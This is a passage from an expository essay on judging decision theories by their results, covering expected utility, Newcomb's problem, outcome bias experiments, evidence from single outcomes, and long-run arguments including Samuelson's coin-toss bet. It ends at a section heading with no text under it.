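# Judging Decision Theories by Long-Run Success: Luck, Track Records and Defeasible Inference

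## What it means to judge a decision theory by its results

A decision theory is a general rule for which option an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The agent is usually a person, but can be anything that can deliberate and act. Psychologists and economists sometimes use such theories to describe or predict what people choose. Used normatively, a decision theory is a claim about how agents ought to choose, so someone who chooses otherwise has made a mistake rather than refuted the theory. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek describes the normative theory as instrumentalist and neutral, because it accepts whatever goals the agent has and concerns only how to reach them.

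If the point of a decision theory is to get agents what they want, then we can judge it by its results: people who follow it should get more of what they want than people who follow some other theory. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, so such a test would be useful. But "results" can mean one evening's winnings or a lifetime's, and they depend on chance and the situations people meet as well as on the theory.

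### Expected utility

The first formal decision theory came out of gambling. Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat corresponded about how players should split the stakes when a game ends early. Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory* that Pascal proposed giving each player the expected value of their position, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This proposal grew into the rule that one should prefer the gamble with the higher expected value.

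Verbeek has a small example. An agent can have $1 for sure, or a lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The expected value of the dollar is $1. The expected value of the ticket is

0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10.

The $10 is an average of the ticket's two possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each is. Nobody who takes the ticket will receive $10, since it pays either $100 or nothing.

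Averaging money soon gives odd advice. Someone who needs her last dollar to eat ought not to stake it on an even chance of $2, yet the expected value is $1 whether she bets or keeps the dollar. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each suggested that the quantity to average is the satisfaction that money brings, which grows more slowly the more money one has. Later theorists let the agent's own values settle the matter, for outcomes of any kind, and "utility" is their word for how much an outcome is worth to the agent. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an option A is

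EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ).

S₁ to Sₙ are the states the world might be in, exactly one of which is actual. P(S) is the probability of state S, and u(A, S) is the utility of what happens if the agent does A in S. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, the agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. Amsterdam is given utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the traveller likes a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, comparing one traveller's 3/4 with another's doesn't show who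 is better off. This makes it hard to compare two people's success, and the usual solution is to suppose agents who want the same thing. Verbeek supposes that the agent with the ticket cares only about money and is neutral towards risk, which means that each further dollar is worth as much to her as the one before. Dollars can then stand in for utilities, and expected utility theory recommends taking the ticket.

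### An outcome, a choice and a rule

Suppose she takes the ticket and wins nothing. We could judge the outcome, her choice, or the rule she used to make it. The outcome is $0, which is worse than the dollar she gave up. Judging her choice means asking whether taking the ticket made sense given what she knew at the time. The rule also covers many other choices.

These are distinct, although they are easy to confuse because a complaint about any of them can take the form "that went badly". Imagine a second agent who takes the same ticket because the number on it is her birthday. Her choice and her prospects are the same as the first agent's, but her rule is a poor one, because she would follow it even if the ticket cost more than it was worth. Conversely, two people who both maximise expected utility may choose differently if one of them believes that the lottery is rigged. So a verdict on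 the choice does not automatically apply to the rule, or the other way round.

### Two theories that disagree: Newcomb's problem

The main rival theories recommend the same option in the $1-or-lottery choice, so results there could hardly show which theory is better. Their recommendations differ when an agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world but does not influence it.

The simple formula above ignores that the probability of a state can depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he does not study. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as the same whether or not he studies. The formula should instead use the probability of the state *if the agent does A*. There are two ways to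 understand that "if", and they yield two decision theories.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs options by how good the news of choosing them would be. It uses ordinary conditional probability, written P(S | A), which is how likely S is on the supposition that the agent does A:

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × u(A, S).

Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs options by what they would cause. One standard formulation replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would hold if the agent did A, keeping fixed everything the act cannot influence. The two theories agree in the student's case because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it.

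The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in which they disagree, in order, according to Benford (2010), who worked with him, to test his own ideas. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast which it would be, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is very reliable. These are the payoffs:

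| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 90 percent so that they could calculate with it. This means that if an agent one-boxes, the probability is 0.9 that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and likewise for two-boxing. That claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that 90 percent of the agents predicted to one-box do so.

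On EDT, with utility again equal to dollars, the values are

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT the 90 percent drops out. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now will alter that. Let q be the probability, by the agent's lights, that the million is there. Then

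U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. The table shows this without probabilities, since the lower figure in each column is $1,000 more than the upper. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

Another of Nozick's cases, retold by Schmidtz and Wright, may help a reader who finds $900,000 against $101,000 conclusive. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease, and the genes that cause it also incline people towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he notices that if he goes into athletics instead, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, because Joe cannot change who his father is. Causal decision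 theorists think one-boxers make the same mistake of treating a sign of good fortune as a way to bring it about.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is. Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that one-boxers tend to end up far richer. Lewis (1981), himself a two-boxer, took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* from the one-boxers' taunt. Two-boxers dispute that it is fair to compare the two groups' winnings.

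The distinction between a choice and a rule also matters in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist can grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since this will cause a favourable prediction, and can still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are on the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as one way of reconciling the two camps. The claim that "one-boxing pays" may be about the act or the disposition, and causal decision theorists will reject it for the act but accept it for the disposition.

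### Success as necessary, success as sufficient

People who judge decision theories by results seldom say exactly how they think the two are connected. Verbeek states the connection for them and calls it *pragmatic foundationalism*, a name he credits to the philosopher Edward McClennen. The view consists of two claims about procedures of choice, that is, rules.

- Success is necessary. If a procedure fails to produce successful choices, it is not the correct procedure.
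- Success is sufficient. If a choice is successful, the procedure that recommended it is rational.

"Success" here means success by the agent's own goals and preferences. The view is foundationalist because it rests entirely on one assumption, that being rational makes one's life go better.

Some well-known arguments rely on the first claim. McClennen (1990), in the chapter *Pragmatic arguments*, describes their general form, in which a theorist defends a principle of choice by showing that people who reject it will in some situations do less well than they could have done. The money pump is the standard example. Suppose that someone likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A and is willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then C plus a little cash for A. She ends up with A again but has less money, although every trade suited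 her preferences. The argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and it has force only if failure counts against a way of choosing.

McClennen and David Gauthier go further and treat a procedure's success as a reason to adopt it. Verbeek illustrates this with an agent who can take B at once, or wait and choose later between A and C. At the outset she likes A best, then B, then C, but she knows that when only A and C are left, she will prefer C. If she plans for A but follows her preferences as they change, she ends up with C, the worst of the three by her original ranking. If she foresees the change and guards against it, she takes B. If she plans for A and sticks to the plan, which McClennen calls resolute choice, she gets A. On the pragmatic view, resolute choice is the rational procedure because the resolute agent does best. Verbeek presents this argument in order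 to oppose it, but it shows how much would follow from the second claim if it were true.

Both claims look obvious when there is a single choice to make and no chance involved. Suppose an agent who wants only money can take either $1 or $10. If a procedure leads her to take the $1, it has failed, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend it. There seems to be nothing further to ask about a procedure that correctly leads her to take the $10, because her act determines the outcome and judging the act is therefore the same as judging the outcome.

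If the agent takes the lottery ticket and it loses, the first claim implies that her procedure is discredited, but most people would call this bad luck and not fault the procedure. If the ticket wins, the second claim implies that her procedure is vindicated, and so is the birthday rule, which recommended the same ticket. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, a single draw is a poor guide to either the choice or the rule.

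One response is to replace actual success with expected success, as expected utility theory does. A choice is then rational if its prospects were good enough, however it turned out. This seems right for the ticket, but it does little to settle which of two rival theories is better because, as Verbeek remarks, one must still ask which expectations matter. Under both EDT and CDT, an agent should maximise an expectation. The theories differ on which one in Newcomb's problem, so each is successful by its own measure.

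### From one outcome to a verdict on a theory

People turn instead to success over the long run, which seems to depend less on luck than a single result does and to be less biased than a calculation made within one of the theories. This move appears in *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019), a dialogue between two contestants on a game show built around Newcomb's problem. Erica one-boxed and has a million dollars, while Chloe two-boxed and has very little. Erica asks why, if Chloe is so smart, she isn't rich. Chloe answers that she was unlucky, and points to Chris, another two-boxer, who found the million in the opaque box and went home richer than Erica. Erica then appeals to what one-boxers and two-boxers would make on average if they played repeatedly. Chloe accepts the use of averages but objects that there is more money available in Erica's long run than in hers.

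The two of them have taken up three different claims by this point, and there are two more to come before anything follows about which theory is right. With expected utility theory as the rule and Verbeek's ticket as the problem, the whole chain goes like this:

1. On this occasion, an agent who followed the rule did well.
2. Over many such choices, followers of the rule do well on average.
3. They do better on average than followers of rival rules, on a fair comparison.
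4. They will go on doing better in choices that nobody has faced yet.
5. The rule is the correct decision theory.

Each claim goes beyond the one before it. An agent who wins $100 has established the first, but the second is about a long series of tickets, most of which she has never held. The second also requires a measure of doing well, such as an average of about $10 a ticket, a total, a rate of growth, or the shortfall from what the best available rule would have earned. These measures may rank rules differently. The third claim adds a comparison with people who followed another rule, such as always taking the sure dollar, and requires that the difference in results come from the rules and not from the tickets people happened to get. The fourth is about the future, whereas a track record consists of the observed results of following a rule in a finite number of past choices. An inference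 from the record is at best defeasible, meaning that it may be reasonable on present information and still have to be given up when more comes in.

The first four claims are about how people fare, while the fifth is about how they ought to choose. Someone could consistently accept the first four and deny the fifth, as two-boxers do when they admit that one-boxers will always be richer. Deriving the fifth claim from the others requires a further premise that connects faring well with choosing rightly, and pragmatic foundationalism is the boldest candidate for that premise.

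## How little a single outcome shows

According to expected utility theory, an agent who buys Verbeek's lottery ticket follows a better rule than a neighbour who keeps the dollar. But nine times in ten the ticket pays nothing, and the buyer ends up a dollar behind her neighbour. Anyone who ranked the two rules by one draw would therefore usually rank them in the wrong order.

### Two fallacies

It is a mistake to argue that the agent chose badly because her ticket lost. Verbeek calls this the "bad-outcomes-bad-decision-fallacy" and credits it to the economist Robert Frank. He pairs it with the "good-outcomes-good-decision-fallacy", the argument that she chose well because her ticket won. He concludes that where chance plays a large part, success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice, or the procedure behind it, to be rational.

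His conclusion limits what we can prove from an outcome, but leaves open whether an outcome can be evidence. A long run consists of single outcomes. If none of them provided any evidence about a rule, a thousand of them wouldn't either, and nobody could judge a rule by its track record. A single outcome must therefore provide some evidence, at least in some cases, and we can calculate how much.

### Measuring the evidence

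The calculation needs two hypotheses that give the outcome different probabilities. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman takes from the statistician Richard Royall the principle that an outcome supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B, and that the support is stronger the bigger the difference. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds on A are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

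Suppose that a rule is either good, in which case it succeeds 60% of the time, or poor, in which case it succeeds 50% of the time, and that the trials are independent. The likelihood ratios in favour of "good" are

success: 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

failure: 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

If the odds that the rule is good start out even, one success raises them to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 0.55. One failure lowers them to 0.8 to 1, or about 0.44. Someone who has seen the rule succeed once should therefore have nearly the same opinion of it as someone who has seen it fail once.

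With more trials the ratios multiply, so after *s* successes and *f* failures the odds are 1.2ˢ × 0.8ᶠ. To find out how long it takes to become fairly sure, say to reach odds of 20 to 1, it is easier to add logarithms. A success adds ln 1.2 = 0.1823 to the logarithm of the odds, and a failure takes away 0.2231. If the rule is in fact good, the average change per trial is

0.6 × 0.1823 − 0.4 × 0.2231 = 0.0201.

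Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 150 trials on average, because ln 20 = 2.996 and 2.996 / 0.0201 is about 149. As a check, a good rule will typically have 90 successes and 60 failures after 150 trials, which gives odds of 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5 to 1.

Luck can still produce the wrong result in a test of that length. About one time in ten, a good rule will have 82 successes or fewer after 150 trials, and the odds will then favour "poor". A poor rule can also do well by luck, but the chance that the odds will ever reach 20 to 1 in its favour is at most 1 in 20.

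The trials are so uninformative because success is almost equally likely under both hypotheses. If a good rule succeeded 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, two successes in a row would move even odds to 81 to 1. A lottery draw can also be informative if the buyer doubts the seller. Suppose she thinks the ticket is either genuine, with a 1 in 10 chance of $100, or a dud with a 1 in 200 chance, which would make it worth only 50 cents. If the ticket wins, the likelihood ratio in favour of "genuine" is 0.1 / 0.005 = 20, so this one draw provides as much evidence as the 150 trials above. If it loses, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.995, or about 0.90, and she has learned almost nothing. In Verbeek's own example, she already knows that the chance is 1 in 10. She has no second hypothesis for the draw to support, so losing is no evidence that she should have kept her dollar.

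### Records picked out because they are good

These calculations assume that we would have looked at the record however it turned out. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each guess ten flips of a fair coin, and we are shown only someone who got all ten right. Each person has a 1/1,024 chance of doing so by luck, so we should expect about one perfect score, and the chance of at least one is about 62%. The perfect score we are shown is therefore weak evidence that anyone had a method, since luck alone would probably have produced one.

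If we had chosen her before the first flip, her ten successes would be respectable evidence. They would raise the odds that she guesses right 60% of the time, rather than 50%, by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. But we heard about her only because she did well, and we would have heard about anyone else who had done as well. So we have learned only that at least one person in the 1,000 got ten out of ten. If everyone is guessing, the probability of that is 62.4%. If one person has the 60% method and the other 999 are guessing, it is 62.5%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.003, so we have almost no reason to think anybody there has a method. The simplest correction is to ask her to call more flips and count only those.

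Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, picks out a record in this way when she mentions Chris, who two-boxed and found the million. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, about one two-boxer in ten will find the million, so any large group of two-boxers is likely to include someone like Chris, whether or not two-boxing is a good idea. The same is true of the unlucky one-boxer who found nothing.

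### How people judge decisions by their outcomes

Most people would probably agree with Verbeek about the two fallacies if asked, but they commit them anyway. The best-known evidence comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, which reports five experiments by the psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988) on what they called outcome bias.

They knew that it is often sensible to judge a decision by its outcome. If a doctor may have known something we don't, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that the doctor ignored a warning sign. To rule out hidden information of this kind, they gave their subjects all the information the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and then told them the outcome. The outcome should then make no difference to how anyone judges the decision.

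In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which may have narrowed the gap. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

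Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used money and a fair roulette wheel. Forty subjects rated decisions from −30 to 30. In one case, close to Verbeek's, a man could take $20 for sure or a 10% chance of $200, which have the same expected value. Subjects rated his decision to gamble at 2.1 when he won and −4.2 when he lost. Across four such pairs, the gap averaged 9.9 points. Subjects also gave lower ratings to a decision to turn down a gamble if they learned that the man would have won.

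The fifth experiment is the most telling, because students trusted a classmate more after a worse decision that turned out well than after a better one that turned out badly. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, or from a mystery deck of unknown composition. Some students read that the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was wise if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, since a red card is a reason to think that the mystery deck has more red cards in it. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read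 that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

It is less clear why people do this. A bad outcome may draw attention to the arguments against the decision. Baron and Hershey tested this idea by asking subjects to rate the importance of various arguments, and found the predicted pattern in only some cases. Some subjects openly treated luck as a trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

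A sample of 20 is very small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people whom they recruited online, having published their main predictions in advance. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. These are the average ratings, on the same scale from −3 to 3:

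| Who decided | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Aiyer and colleagues found a *d* of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, and calculated 0.53 and 0.21 for the original study. The larger values don't show that the bias has doubled or tripled, because the original participants rated both versions and the new ones rated only one.

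The replication leaves little doubt that outcomes influence how people rate this decision, but the size of the effect is less certain. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded, which may have suggested that success mattered. Some who gave the physician a low rating objected to his deciding for the patient, so the version in which the patient decides is a cleaner test. Unlike the students of 1988, most participants thought that outcomes *should* count, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings were therefore consistent with their own standard, though they may have been mistaken. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count. Their ratings averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a *d* of 0.64, but with so few people the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

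Something similar may happen before the outcome is known. Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Expected utility theory gives no reason for this, because raising the chance of a given prize from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as raising it from 80% to 90%. Lewis and Simmons suggest that people judge the effort by the outcome they expect, so effort that will probably fail looks like a bad decision in advance.

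### When an outcome does show something about the choice

None of these experiments shows that it is always a mistake to judge decisions by their outcomes. Hershey and Baron themselves complained in 1992 that other research had failed to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether they are wrong to. Bronfman defends the practice more directly, arguing that when a prediction fails, this is often evidence that it wasn't rational to make it.

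His example is a fictional basketball star, LeBron Jones, who must choose between staying in Cleveland and moving to Miami. You read everything about the salaries, the teammates and the loyalty of the fans, and decide that the evidence makes it more likely that he will stay. He moves to Miami. It is natural to say that you were reasonable and unlucky, and that nothing you learned afterwards can alter what your evidence supported at the time. Bronfman thinks that this is too quick. Let R be the hypothesis that, given your evidence, it was rational to be more confident that he would stay than that he would go. The argument has three premises:

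1. Before the announcement, you should be more confident that he will stay if you assume that R is true than if you assume that R is false.
2. In general, if something is more to be expected on a hypothesis than on its negation, then learning that it happened is evidence for the hypothesis, and learning that it didn't is evidence against.
3. There is no special reason to exempt hypotheses about what it is rational to believe.

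So when he goes to Miami, you gain some evidence against R.

The second premise is the same idea as the likelihood ratio, and most of the dispute is over the first. Bronfman defends it by comparing rationality to an expert. If you are unsure how to read a set of laws, you should be more confident that a ruling is legal if you suppose that an excellent lawyer with the same texts thinks so. Perfect reasoning about the texts deserves at least as much deference as the lawyer. One could object that you should weigh the evidence itself, not opinions about what it supports. Bronfman answers with the example of a drug that makes people reason absurdly about flowers without noticing. If you learn that someone slipped it to you before you worked out whether some flowers would bloom, you should trust your conclusion less, even if your reasoning happened to be perfect.

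He admits that the first premise has exceptions. Suppose passengers on a sinking ship will crowd into the life raft if the evidence supports confidence that the raft will reach shore, and that crowding makes it less likely to get there. Assuming that confidence is rational then gives us a reason to expect the raft to fail, but few ordinary predictions are like this.

Good evidence is sometimes misleading, but a surprising outcome still counts as evidence even if you explain it that way. Bronfman imagines someone who picks either a fair coin or a two-headed coin and flips ten heads in a row. If your odds that the coin was fair were 10,000 to 1 beforehand, they should now be about 10 to 1. You can still think that the coin is fair and that something improbable happened, but you can't say that the ten heads were no evidence. Bronfman also separates evidence from blame. It may be unfair to criticise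 you using an outcome you couldn't have known, but the critic may still be right that there was a better way to read the evidence.

Bronfman does not estimate how strong the evidence is, but in his main example it would be weak. Suppose you are 80% sure that your information supported a 60% probability that he would stay, and otherwise think it supported only 40%. If you treat these probabilities as expert opinions, the probability that he leaves is 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second. When he leaves, your odds that you read the information correctly fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, so you should now be about 73% sure. That change is far too small to justify the confidence with which people say they should have known.

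The argument also requires that you were unsure what your evidence supported. Bronfman allows that if you were rightly certain, no outcome could change your mind about it. His view and Baron and Hershey's can therefore both be right. With a fair roulette wheel or an honest lottery, everybody knows the odds, and losing shows nothing about whether the bet was reasonable. Outside the laboratory, the surgeon's 8% is an estimate from imperfect records of other patients. A death on the operating table is then slight evidence that the estimate was too low, and perhaps that a careful reader of the records would have seen this. Hedden describes a similar case in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. A juror must estimate how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of track, and she gives a higher figure if she knows that a train did derail there. That could be reasonable if she was already unsure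 how to weigh the testimony.

All this concerns whether the agent's expectations were right. A decision theory specifies what she should do given those expectations. If an expected utility maximiser loses a bet on LeBron, the loss counts a little against her probabilities, but an agent with the same probabilities and a different decision theory would have been just as surprised. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential and a causal decision theorist can agree that a one-boxer has a 90% chance of finding the million. When Erica one-boxes and finds it, the likelihood ratio between their theories is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the outcome gives neither of them a reason to change theories.

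The calculation with the 60% and 50% rules has the same limit. "Good" there meant only that the rule succeeds 60% of the time, so odds of 20 to 1 that a rule is good are only odds about its success rate. Bronfman notes that a superstitious method of choosing lottery numbers could turn out to be reliable if someone had rigged the lottery to suit it, even though nobody had any reason to trust the method beforehand. If the lottery were rigged to suit the agent who chose her ticket by her birthday, 150 draws might convince us that her rule wins, but we would still have to ask whether she had been rational to follow it.

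## Why many choices favour expected utility, and what that says about one choice

Suppose the agent and her neighbour face Verbeek's choice every week, with a fresh lottery each time. She always takes the ticket, and he always keeps the dollar. After *n* weeks he has *n* dollars, and she has $100 for each win. As long as *n* is below 100, a single win puts her ahead, so she is behind only if every ticket has lost, which has probability 0.9ⁿ.

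| Draws | Probability that she is behind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 44 | 1% |

The fall isn't perfectly steady. From the 101st week one win is no longer enough, so the figure rises from about 3 in 100,000 after 99 draws to about 3 in 10,000 after 101. It then starts falling again and approaches zero in the long run.

The claim that taking tickets is the better policy is mostly mathematical. To conclude that she should therefore take one even if nobody will ever offer her another, we also need a reason why a series she will never face should matter to this choice.

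### The law of large numbers

According to the weak law of large numbers, if independent trials all have the same expected value, their average result will probably be close to that value over enough trials. More exactly, for any margin, however small, the probability that the average misses the expected value by more than that margin approaches zero as the number of trials grows. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a fair coin to show how quickly this can happen. The probability of getting 40% tails or fewer is 0.377 in ten tosses, 0.028 in a hundred, and less than one in a million in a thousand.

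To see why the law holds, compare how fast her expected lead grows with how fast the luck does. A winning ticket pays $90 more than its expected value of $10, and a losing one pays $10 less. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, is

0.1 × 90² + 0.9 × 10² = 900,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is $30. When draws are independent their variances add up, so the total from *n* tickets has a variance of 900*n* and a standard deviation of $30 × √n. Her expected lead over her neighbour is $9 × *n*. After 100 draws she can expect to be $900 ahead, with a standard deviation of $300. After 10,000 draws the lead is $90,000 and the standard deviation is only $3,000.

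Chebyshev's inequality proves this. The probability that a quantity lands at least a distance *d* from its expected value is at most its variance divided by *d*². To fall behind, she must end up more than 9*n* dollars below her expected total, which has a probability of at most 900*n* / (9*n*)², or about 11/*n*. This bound is crude, allowing a 25% chance after 44 draws when the true figure is 1%, but it goes to zero as *n* grows.

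The law does not imply that good and bad luck cancel out. The standard deviation of her total grew from $300 after 100 draws to $3,000 after 10,000, so in dollars she is likely to be further from her expected total after 10,000 draws. Only her average settles down, because the number of draws grew by a factor of 100 while the standard deviation of the total grew by a factor of 10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* credits a version of the long-run argument for expected utility to the mathematician William Feller. Over a long series of choices, a policy's total earnings will probably be close, in proportion, to the sum of the expected values of the options it selects. Maximising expected value each time makes that sum as large as possible, so it will almost certainly earn more than a policy whose sum is clearly smaller. On this argument, we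 should therefore maximise expected value in each choice.

### What the argument assumes

Each assumption behind this result can fail, and small changes to the lottery show what happens when it does.

- The draws must be independent. If all her tickets carry the same number and one draw settles them all, then buying 44 of them leaves her behind 90% of the time, just as buying one does. Casino games are independent but medical choices may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a patient whose first course of antibiotics fails, which makes the next course more likely to fail too.
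- The stakes must be comparable. Suppose that one of the 44 choices is between $10,000 for sure and a 10% chance of $1,000,000. If she loses that gamble, the other 43 tickets cannot make up the difference even if they all win, so she is again behind 90% of the time.
- The gains must add up. A tenth prize of $100 has to be worth as much to her as the first. Few people would value $10 million from ten games of roulette at ten times $1 million from one. Gains that multiply from round to round break the assumption in another way, and then the average can mislead badly.
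- There must be enough rounds. A ticket with a one in a million chance of $10 million also has an expected value of $10. Someone who takes 10,000 of these is behind the neighbour 99% of the time.
- She must survive to play them. If she has to pay a dollar for each ticket and starts with only $10, there is a 35% chance that she runs out of money before her first win.

The choices need not be identical, though critics often suppose they must be. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, a post on the same website as the textbook, extends the result to a series of different problems, using theorems about sums of unlike random quantities. The theorems require the problems to be independent and no single one to dwarf the rest, and early choices must not affect which problems come later. The post also answers the objection that an agent could *minimise* expected utility in her first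 10¹⁰⁰ choices, maximise it ever after, and earn the same average in the infinite limit as someone who had always maximised it. The law of large numbers is useful well before that limit. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 with a probability of about 0.97, and an agent who minimised expected utility would have gained little from her first 100 choices.

The one-in-a-million ticket raises a harder problem. It has the same expected value as Verbeek's ticket, so expected utility theory gives a risk-neutral person the same advice about both. Yet over any number of choices a person could make in a lifetime, keeping the dollar will almost certainly turn out to be the better policy. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a more extreme case. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a coin toss that brings everyone fifty years of agony if it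 lands tails and bliss if it lands heads. The bliss is so great that accepting has the higher expected utility, although the probability that heads will ever come up is one in a number too long to write out. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy. So if we should follow whichever policy will almost certainly turn out best, we should sometimes *not* maximise expected utility. Kosonen concludes that the long-run argument cannot show that we should always maximise it, and this seems right. The argument supports expected utility only where good outcomes are likely enough to occur within the number of choices we actually face.

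### Samuelson's colleague

Even where every assumption holds, a high probability of coming out ahead is not by itself a reason to prefer the series. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point with a story retold in The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* Around 1960, he offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss. The colleague would win $200 if he called it correctly and lose $100 if he didn't. He declined because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he was willing to take a hundred such bets.

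Most people can see why Samuelson's colleague would want a hundred bets. Their expected gain is $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he called 33 or fewer tosses correctly, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. But Samuelson thought his colleague had misunderstood the law of large numbers, and compared the mistake to thinking that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. Each extra ship adds to the amount the insurer could lose, just as each extra ticket adds to the spread of the agent's total.

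Samuelson replied with a theorem in his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*. Someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to, must refuse the whole series. The proof starts from the last bet. Whatever has happened in the first 99, this person would rather stop than take the hundredth, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

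Everything depends on the condition that he would refuse *at every level*. An agent who meets it has the utility function −e^(−x), where *x* is his gain in hundreds of dollars. With no bets his utility is −1. One bet has an expected utility of

−(0.5 × e⁻² + 0.5 × e¹) = −1.427,

and because the bets are independent, *n* of them have an expected utility of −(1.427ⁿ). Two bets come to −2.036, and each further bet makes things worse. Economists say that this agent has *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that what he has already won or lost makes no difference to which gambles he will take.

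The colleague may not have been someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Suppose his utility is his total gain in dollars when he is ahead, and 2.5 times his total loss when he is behind, which fits the reason he gave. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets leave him $400 ahead a quarter of the time, $100 ahead half of the time and $200 behind a quarter of the time, so they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, and he accepts. The theorem does not apply to him because he would accept a single bet at some levels. Once he is $200 up, for example, he would take another toss because it cannot put him behind. So the theorem is correct, but it does not show that the colleague was inconsistent unless we also know what he would do after winning or losing a few times.

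### Peirce's two packs

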